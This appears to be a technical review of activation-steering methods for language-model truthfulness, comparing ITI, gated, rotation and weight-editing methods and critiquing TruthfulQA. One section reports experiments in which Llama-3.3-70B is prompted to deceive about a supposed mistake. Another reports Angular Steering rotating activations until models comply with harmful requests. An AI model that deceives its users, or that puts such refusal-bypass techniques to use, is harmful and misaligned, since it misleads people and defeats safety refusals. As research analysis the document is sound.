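A team at Google DeepMind came to a similar conclusion with Gemini 1.5, which has since been superseded but was much more capable than LLaMA-7B. Early evidence suggested that mean-difference vectors didn't work on it, so the team used gradient descent to train a vector that made the correct option more probable relative to an incorrect one. They trained it on 256 TruthfulQA questions and rescaled it to about 5% of the typical activation length.

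On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 points, while putting the same 256 questions in the prompt raised it by only 4, from 74.6% to 78.8%. On the second version, the vector raised accuracy by almost 18 points, to 92.6%, but the prompt with 256 examples reached 95%. The gap between the two methods is only a handful of questions, so it is best treated as a tie. The vector worked about as well as before, but the new model learned much better from examples. The team concluded that the vector's earlier advantage came largely from the old model's weakness at learning from examples.

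Steering also lost other benefits on the second version. Steered answers to open questions had won 56.6% of comparisons with unsteered ones on the first version, but they were slightly worse on the second. The team confirmed the second result by rating pairs of answers without knowing which answer was steered. An internal team that had strongly preferred steering on the first version now strongly preferred a written instruction.

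The apparent evidence of transfer came from a labelling error. The vector had seemed to raise accuracy on one part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, from 25% to 56%. The team later found that the labels were reversed for every question. If each question had two possible answers, accuracy actually fell from 75% to 44%. The team now thinks the vectors at best left performance on HaluEval unchanged.

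On the first version, the team found vectors that added about 11 points on TruthfulQA while keeping accuracy on a range of multiple-choice tests. But when the model reasoned in writing before it answered, steering lowered its MMLU score and helped only slightly on TruthfulQA. We would expect this if the damage from steering builds up over a long answer.

A vector could still be the better choice where space, computation or the number of parameters matters, provided that it doesn't harm the rest of the model's work. A prompt with 256 examples uses space and computation every time the model runs, while a fixed vector uses almost none. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, also matched or beat the vector in both versions, but it needs thousands of times as many parameters in a model of typical depth.

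### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

The Gemini team also came to doubt that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions measure truthfulness. On the first version of the model, training the vector with one update on one question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. One question can't teach a model about history, nutrition and law. It might bring out knowledge the model already has, or equally teach it what a correct TruthfulQA option looks like.

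Many correct options share stock phrases. In the advertising category, the reference answers to 6 of the 13 questions begin with "People would disagree". Several answers about conspiracies begin with "Nothing in particular". A vector built from other questions in the same benchmark could easily favour such phrases, which would gain points on all of these questions without improving the model's knowledge. *DISCO* (2025) gives another example, listing "There is no objectively correct answer" as the right response to the question about razors. Cutting each question to two options, as the benchmark's creators recommend, doesn't remove stock phrases.

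Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for models that have seen none of its questions, and they suspected that giving a model examples would make it look more truthful than it would be on real tasks. This applies equally to the prompts that beat ITI and to ITI itself, which gets its vectors from the benchmark's own answers. Testing on held-out questions prevents a method from memorising the answers it is tested on, but the method can still learn the style that the benchmark's answers share.

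Some reference answers are also disputed. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with 7 of their labels. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes, and note that the differences between the models they tested were mostly larger than the rate of disagreement. Many gains from steering are smaller than that rate. A wrong label doesn't by itself favour a steered model over an unsteered one, but a vector trained on wrong labels can steer the model towards the same errors.

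Using a language model to label the training answers adds more uncertainty. Sun and colleagues had two models, QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.6, label the same 408 answers, and the labels differed on 66 of them. Of the 277 answers that QwQ-32B labeled truthful, Claude labeled 55 as not truthful.

Scores from different years aren't strictly comparable either. OpenAI has retired the GPT-3 models on which the original graders were based, and the newer version of TruthfulQA has 791 questions instead of 817. The 2026 comparison of ITI with activation addition used graders based on Llama 2, while *DISCO* prompts a language model to rate informativeness from 0 to 1 and counts ratings of 0.5 or higher as informative. So a true\*informative score of 65% in one paper may not mean better answers than 60% in another.

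## Steering only when needed, and rotating instead of adding

A fixed vector is added at the same strength whether the model's answer was going to be right or wrong. Some researchers therefore steer only when an answer seems to be going wrong, and others rotate the activation instead of adding to it. Lowering the steering strength α also reduces harmful flips, but it reduces helpful ones as well. A remedy is an improvement only if it corrects more answers for the same number spoiled. Most of the papers don't report flip counts, so we often have to judge this from accuracy and side effects.

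### Letting a probe set the strength

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, keep ITI's additions to attention heads but let a probe decide how strong each one is. The head's output a becomes

a′ = a + α(1 − p(a) + β)v

where p(a) is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is true. With β = 0, an output that the probe rates 90% likely to be true gets a tenth of the full push, and one rated 20% likely gets four fifths. A positive β adds the same amount to every push, so even an output that the probe is sure about gets some steering. They also sort the training questions into clusters and give each cluster its own probes, heads and vectors.

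On LLaMA-7B, the results were:

| | True | True\*informative | MC1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.0% | 23.1% | 25.3% | 2.16 |
| ITI | 38.1% | 29.9% | 28.7% | 2.88 |
| Adaptive steering | 58.0% | 42.3% | 28.8% | 2.43 |

(The unsteered score is lower than the 30.5% that Li and colleagues reported for the same model, so it's only safe to compare scores within the table.)

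Adaptive steering scored higher than ITI on written answers and did less damage to text prediction, which looks like an improvement in the trade-off. But its advantage on MC1 was only 0.1 points, or about one question out of 817. The share of true answers rose by 34 points and the combined true\*informative score by only 19, so much of the gain came from answers that said less. In a separate test with few examples, putting the examples in the prompt gave a true\*informative score of 39.5%, against 39.1% for adaptive steering, and a much higher MC1 score (35.1% against 26.7%).

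LITO and the discriminant-analysis method also adjust the strength. In *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train networks to choose the heads and the direction as well as the strength for each question. Their method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's true\*informative score from 62.0% to 85.1% and reached 63.3% on MC1. The strength depends on how far apart the network predicts true and false answers will be in each head, and the method doesn't check whether the model was already going to answer correctly. The training also rewards the answer that TruthfulQA marks as best over other true answers, so some of the gain could come from learning how the benchmark's best answers are phrased.

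*Steering When Necessary*, the 2025 paper that tested ITI on trivia questions, uses a detector to monitor the model's activations as it writes. Steering starts when the detector finds signs that the answer is going wrong. The model may already have written something false by then, so the program backs up several tokens and has the model write them again with steering on. This can correct the mistake, but if the detector is wrong, it can also make the model rewrite a correct passage.

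### Pushing only from the wrong side of a boundary

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares adding a fixed vector with two methods that leave some tokens unchanged. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that described a mistake it had supposedly made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and told it to deflect questions about the mistake. They tested whether steering would make it admit the mistake.

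They trained a probe on honest and dishonest responses to 50 such scenarios. Let v̂ be the probe's weights rescaled to length 1. A token's position is then ρ = h·v̂, and the probe's decision boundary is at some position m, with honest responses above it. The three methods are:

| Method | Tokens steered | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | All | h + αΔv̂ |
| Move to a target | Those with ρ < m | h + (s − ρ)v̂ |
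| Mirror | Those with ρ < m | h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ |

Here Δ is the distance between the average honest and dishonest positions. The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest positions. With α = 1, the mirror method moves a token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

The strengths chosen for the honesty tests were much larger than that: 4 for the fixed push, 36 for the target and 4 for the mirror. To see what they do, suppose the average dishonest position is −1, the average honest position is 1, the boundary is at 0, and σ is 0.2. (These positions are invented.)

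| Position before steering | Fixed push | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | 8.2 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

All three methods push a clearly dishonest token far beyond the normal honest range. They differ most on a token just below the boundary. The target method sends it to the same distant position as every other token it steers, while the mirror method moves it only a little.

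A language model graded the answers for honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. The table also reports results on the MASK honesty benchmark and the MMLU exam at the same steering strengths.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | MASK | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed push | 75 | 89 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

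With a prompt asking it to be honest, the unsteered model scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence.

The target method scored 4 points higher than the fixed push on MASK but about 3 points lower on MMLU, so it seems to make the same trade-off between honesty and general knowledge. The paper's explanation is that, on Llama, many tokens in ordinary exam questions fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the method treats them as dishonest and pushes them all the way to the target.

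The mirror method did much better, scoring nearly as high as the fixed push on MASK and losing only about a quarter as much on MMLU. It uses the same boundary as the target method, so its advantage comes from pushing doubtful tokens gently, not from leaving more of them unchanged.

The result is less clear in the main honesty test, where the mirror method scored 13 points below the fixed push. The gap was wider on Qwen3.6-27B, where honesty rose from 31 to 80 with the fixed push, 66 with the target method and 54 with the mirror method. A weaker fixed push might have matched the mirror method's honesty and done less damage than the one in the table, so the fairest test would compare the methods at equal honesty.

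These scores also depend on steering the prompt. When the researchers steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts to answer.

In another test, they steered the two impostors in the game Among Us, who have to lie to win. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror. The paper attributes this to honesty because neither method measurably reduced the model's capabilities. But the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points with the same honesty vector, so the impostors may have lost some of those games because they played badly.

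All of this concerns whether a model will say what it already knows. The prompt describes the mistake, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. A model that repeats a popular misconception may have activations on the honest side of the boundary, and then neither selective method would steer it.

### Always-on and gated intervention on mathematics problems

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the flip counts missing from the honesty tests. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A classifier used the activations from the last part of each solution to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. At its best layer, it rated a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random right one 87% of the time.

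They intervened just before the model gave its answer, either on every problem or only on the 12.3% that the classifier flagged. Some interventions inserted text prompting the model to keep working. Others subtracted a small multiple of a vector pointing from the middle of a solution towards its end, which also encourages the model to continue.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy, always on | Change in accuracy, gated |
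|---|---|---|
| Insert "Step" | −1.59 points | +0.91 |
| Insert a sentence about double-checking | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert a sentence starting "Wait" | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Insert a sentence starting "Hmm" | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Vector in the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Vector in five middle layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

Gating prevented very large losses from the inserted sentences, though two of the sentences still lowered accuracy slightly. It raised the vector's gain from about 5 or 6 problems to 10. Gating helps less when an intervention does little harm without it, as was the case for the vector.

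Sun and colleagues report that inserting the word "Step" corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the classifier flagged, but spoiled 14 solutions that had been right. The net gain of 12 problems matches the 0.91 points in the table. If correcting and spoiling a solution were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so even this gain could be luck.

The published percentage implies that the classifier flagged about 162 solutions, so about 72 of them were right. The intervention therefore fixed 29% of the flagged wrong solutions and broke 19% of the flagged right ones. Inserting "Step" everywhere reduced the number of correct solutions by 21 overall, so it must have reduced it by 33 among the solutions the classifier hadn't flagged.

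Their own steering method does better on long problems. At each step of a solution, it compares the activation with the average for correct solutions at that step, and moves it back toward that average if it is too far away. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps, and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven. At least 97% of the answers that were already right stayed right.

The six-step percentages are consistent with 171 problems, of which the model got 129 right before steering and 142 after. The method must have corrected about a third of the 42 wrong answers and spoiled at most a few right ones, a much better ratio of corrected to spoiled answers than 26 to 14. But accuracy hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer, and most of this model's solutions are that short.

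### False alarms set a floor on harmful flips

Suppose a model gets a share e of questions wrong, and a detector wrongly flags a share q of the right answers. If steering spoils a share b of the right answers it touches, then the share of all questions it spoils is

(1 − e) · q · b

This is zero only if the detector never raises a false alarm or steering never spoils an answer. For a given detector and push, it is a minimum that changing the vector strength elsewhere can't remove. The value of b may also be higher among false alarms than among right answers in general, because a detector is more likely to flag low-confidence answers.

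The earlier break-even rule still applies, but only to the flagged answers. Steering helps if the share of flagged answers that are wrong is greater than b/(f + b), where f and b are the fix and break rates among flagged answers. For the inserted "Step", 56% of the flagged solutions were wrong, which is above the break-even share of 40%.

Steering only when needed is harder with a more accurate model. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so only 17% of the flagged answers are wrong. Steering the flagged answers would correct about 4 and spoil about 14, assuming the same fix and break rates as ITI on Llama 2.

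The same detector would be useful on Llama 2 itself, which got 70% of its TruthfulQA questions wrong. The table shows how the detector would change the flip counts from the 409 test questions, assuming that flagged answers flip as often as others.

| | Helpful / harmful, always on | Helpful / harmful, gated | Net change, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, α = 15 | 26 / 9 | 21 / 2 | +19 |
| ITI, α = 200 | 58 / 82 | 46 / 16 | +30 |
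| Random guessing | 65 / 94 | 52 / 19 | +33 |

Gating barely improves ITI at its recommended strength, where the net gain was already 17. It helps much more at α = 200, and most of all with random guesses. This is because the detector flags answers that are probably wrong, and replacing a wrong answer with a guess can't lower accuracy. So when a gated method raises accuracy, most of the gain may come from the detector. A good control would be to gate random answers, or a random vector, with the same detector.

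Methods that check every token are also more likely to interfere with a right answer the longer it is. If a detector had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each token in a right answer, independently of the others, it would interfere with about 63% of right answers 100 tokens long. Real false alarms probably cluster, which would make that share smaller.

Detectors may also work less well on new material. Sun and colleagues found that their detector's score fell from 87% to 73% on harder mathematics problems and to 64% on MMLU. Guessing would score 50%. On the original mathematics problems, the score fell to 60% when they removed the instructions on how to set out the solution.

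### How Householder pseudo-rotation works

Pham and Nguyen's method, Householder pseudo-rotation, combines a gate with a rotation. It edits whole-layer activations at the five layers where a probe best separates true answers from false ones.

The probe's boundary passes through the origin. For an activation a and probe weights w, the probe judges the activation true if w·a is positive, and the method then leaves it alone. Otherwise the program computes its mirror image on the other side of the boundary:

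r = a − 2(w·a / w·w)w

Reflection doesn't change the activation's length. A small neural network then predicts how far the activation should turn. If the predicted angle is γ and the angle between a and r is δ, the edited activation is

a′ = [sin(γ)/sin(δ)] r + [sin(δ − γ)/sin(δ)] a

When γ = 0, this returns the original activation, and when γ = δ, it returns the reflection. Other values of γ rotate the activation part of the way to the reflection or past it, without changing its length.

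For example, let a = (−3, 4) and w = (1, 0). The probe classifies a as false because w·a = −3 is negative. The reflection of a is (3, 4), which is 74° away. If the network predicts a rotation of 100°, the activation turns past the reflection to about (4.5, 2.3). The original, reflected and rotated vectors all have length 5.

The network learns from matched true and false answers to the same question. It learns to predict the angle between a false answer's activation and the matching true one, and to predict zero for a true answer's activation. If the probe mistakenly flags a true answer as false, the predicted rotation should therefore be small.

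### More corrections, and more spoiled answers

On the 409 test questions, Llama 2's flips were:

| | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, α = 15 | 6.36% | 2.20% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 33.74% |
| Pseudo-rotation | 28.85% | 6.60% | 41.0% | 22.3% | 51.83% |

Pseudo-rotation spoiled more answers than ITI (27 compared with 9), but it also corrected many more (118 compared with 26). It corrected 4.4 answers for each one it spoiled, while ITI corrected 2.9. ITI's accuracy stayed well below pseudo-rotation's at every strength that Zhan and colleagues tried.

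It would still be a bad choice for a model that is usually right. Its break-even error rate is 35%, lower than ITI's 45%, but at these rates a model that got 20% of the questions wrong would lose almost 10 points.

The results for other models fit this pattern. The Llama 2 rates predict a gain of 17.9 points for Llama 3, which gained 15.9. They predict a gain of 6.6 points for Mistral, which started at 54.3% and gained only 0.7 points, or three questions.

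All three models ended up with similar MC1 scores (51.8%, 52.3% and 55.0%), although they started between 29.6% and 54.3%. Their MC2 scores were even closer, at 71.0%, 71.7% and 72.1%. This may be because the added probe and network determine many of the answers more than the models' own knowledge does.

Multiple-choice scoring makes this easy because the model has to process each option's text, which lets the probe judge whether that text looks true. The method can then edit the activations only for false options. ITI can't do this, because it adds the same vector to every option.

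The gains were much smaller when the models wrote their own answers, where the probe has no finished options to judge. On the score that compares wording with the reference answers, Llama 2 rose from 38.4% to 42.3%, only slightly above ITI's 41.6%, and Llama 3 rose from 43.3% to 44.7%. A gain of 22 points on MC1, compared with about 4 points on written answers, suggests that much of the improvement was in recognising true answers.

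### Does keeping the length explain the gain?

Pham and Nguyen attribute the gain to keeping activation lengths unchanged. But unlike ITI, their method also uses a gate, chooses a separate angle for each activation, and edits different parts of the model.

The paper's ablation separates some of these changes by removing the angle network and using only the reflection. On Llama 2, this gave an MC1 accuracy of 30.07%, against 29.58% without editing, a difference of two questions. On Llama 3 and Mistral, reflection alone lowered accuracy by about half a point. Reflection keeps the length and uses the same gate, so preserving length and gating the edits are not enough to produce the gain.

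The predicted angle matters, but we can't tell whether it needs to vary between activations. Reflecting an activation that lies close to the boundary hardly turns it, so reflection may be too weak an edit. Turning every flagged activation by the same larger angle would show how much the network's predicted angles add.

Pham and Nguyen also tested a network that predicts the whole difference between a false activation and its matching true one, then adds it without preserving the activation's length. It scored 33.74% on Llama 2, the same as ITI, and lowered accuracy on the other two models. So learning a separate edit for each activation isn't enough either. This is some evidence for the rotation, although the network may have done worse only because 4,096 numbers are harder to learn than one angle.

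Given this evidence, preserving length may help a little, but it can't be the main reason for the gain. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which restoring the original length after adding a vector made little difference.

### Turning activations around a circle

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations without predicting an angle for each. They choose a plane inside the activation space and turn the part of each activation that lies in it to a chosen angle θ. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane, and h_P is the part of h in the plane, then

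h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The rest of the activation stays the same, and so does the activation's total length. The vector b₁ is a mean difference, here between activations on harmful and harmless requests. The vector b₂ comes from the main direction in which that difference varies between layers.

They point out that ordinary activation addition also acts as a rotation, because each block receives a normalised copy of the activation. The two methods therefore differ mainly in the plane and angle of rotation.

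An adaptive version rotates only the activations that already point towards the behaviour. Vu and Nguyen applied it to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, setting the rotation angle θ to every multiple of 10° around the circle. Over the full circle, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them, then back to refusing.

Vu and Nguyen also ran small versions of six benchmarks at each angle, including TruthfulQA, MMLU and GSM8K. In most models, accuracy stayed close to the unsteered level at all angles, and was sometimes higher. But Qwen2.5-3B's scores on all the benchmarks dropped at angles between 160° and 280°. They think other features lie in the same plane in this model.

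Each small benchmark has only 100 questions, so one score can easily be off by 5 points, and a modest loss would be hard to detect. The edits may also be small even when the rotation angle is large. If a tenth of an activation's length lies in the plane, turning that part by 180° turns the whole activation by only about 11°. Rotation can't change the activation by more than this, which is a useful safety limit, but adding a vector with a similar limit on its size might be just as harmless.

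The gate also helped. Without it, the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text. The adaptive version, which uses the gate, produced output closer to what the unsteered models would write. These experiments steered refusal, and another set steered emotions. They show that a rotation can leave TruthfulQA scores mostly intact, but not that it can correct false answers.

### Building the vector into selected weights

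*Steer2Edit*, by Sun and colleagues (not the group that ran the GSM8K experiment), uses a steering vector to determine how to change the weights of individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons, so no edit is needed at run time.

Suppose one of these components multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. The method replaces W with

W + λv̂k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is the steering vector for that layer, rescaled to length 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv̂ rescaled to length 1. This changes the component's output only along v̂. If the original output contained an amount c of that direction, the new output contains

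c(1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖)

So the edit multiplies what the component already writes along the truthful direction, whereas ITI adds a constant.

To choose λ, the researchers measure the cosine similarity g between v and the component's output for its average input:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρs, 0) / [ρ(1 − s)]

ρ limits the total amount of editing, and s controls how many components the method leaves unedited. With ρ = 1 and s = 0.2, a component with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.125, one with g = 0.1 gets no edit, and one with g = −0.5 gets λ = −0.375, which weakens it.

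Scaling a component's output is more selective than adding a vector to the whole stream, but it can still turn correct answers into wrong ones. A component that favours truth on average may push the other way on some questions, and scaling strengthens that push too. If a component writes +3 along the truthful direction for one question and −1 for another, multiplying by 1.5 gives +4.5 and −1.5, which pushes the model further from the truth on the second question.

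Sun and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one. At the same average accuracy on other tasks, their method scored 9.8% higher for truthfulness than the best of three steering methods. Holding the side effects constant makes this a good test of whether a method improves the trade-off, but it doesn't measure how many true answers became false. The most successful edits for truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, as ITI's design assumes.

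### What the remedies cost

ITI needs only a few hundred labelled answers and can run without extra computation if its vectors are added to the model's biases. The alternatives differ mostly in how much training they require.

| Method | Data | Training or tuning | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive steering, Wang and colleagues | As few as 40 examples | Probes for each cluster | A small fixed cost per token |
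| Boundary methods | 50 scenarios with honest and dishonest responses | One probe per layer, then a search over layers and strengths | None measurable |
| Nudging towards correct solutions, Sun and colleagues | Solutions to 7,473 training problems | Average path and thresholds for each step | 38% more time per problem in the prototype |
| Pseudo-rotation, Pham and Nguyen | About 368 questions with true and false answers | A probe and an angle network per edited layer | 13–15% fewer answers per second |
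| Angular steering, Vu and Nguyen | 416 harmful and 512 harmless requests | No training, but a search for the best angle | A projection and a rotation at every steered point |
| Steer2Edit | The model's own answers, labelled true or false | No training, but a search over three settings | None |

Some of these speed figures depend more on the program than on the method. The 38% slowdown comes from a prototype that recomputes the whole text for every new token, while the steering calculations take about a tenth of a millisecond per problem. In Pham and Nguyen's tests, ITI ran 10–12% slower than the unsteered models because their program added the steering vectors at run time.

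Steer2Edit is the easiest to deploy, since the result is an ordinary model with slightly different weights. But turning the edit off for a single question requires keeping the original weights too. The gated methods can turn steering off for individual questions, but they need a detector that works on the questions users actually ask, and building one may require far more labelled answers than the steering vector did.
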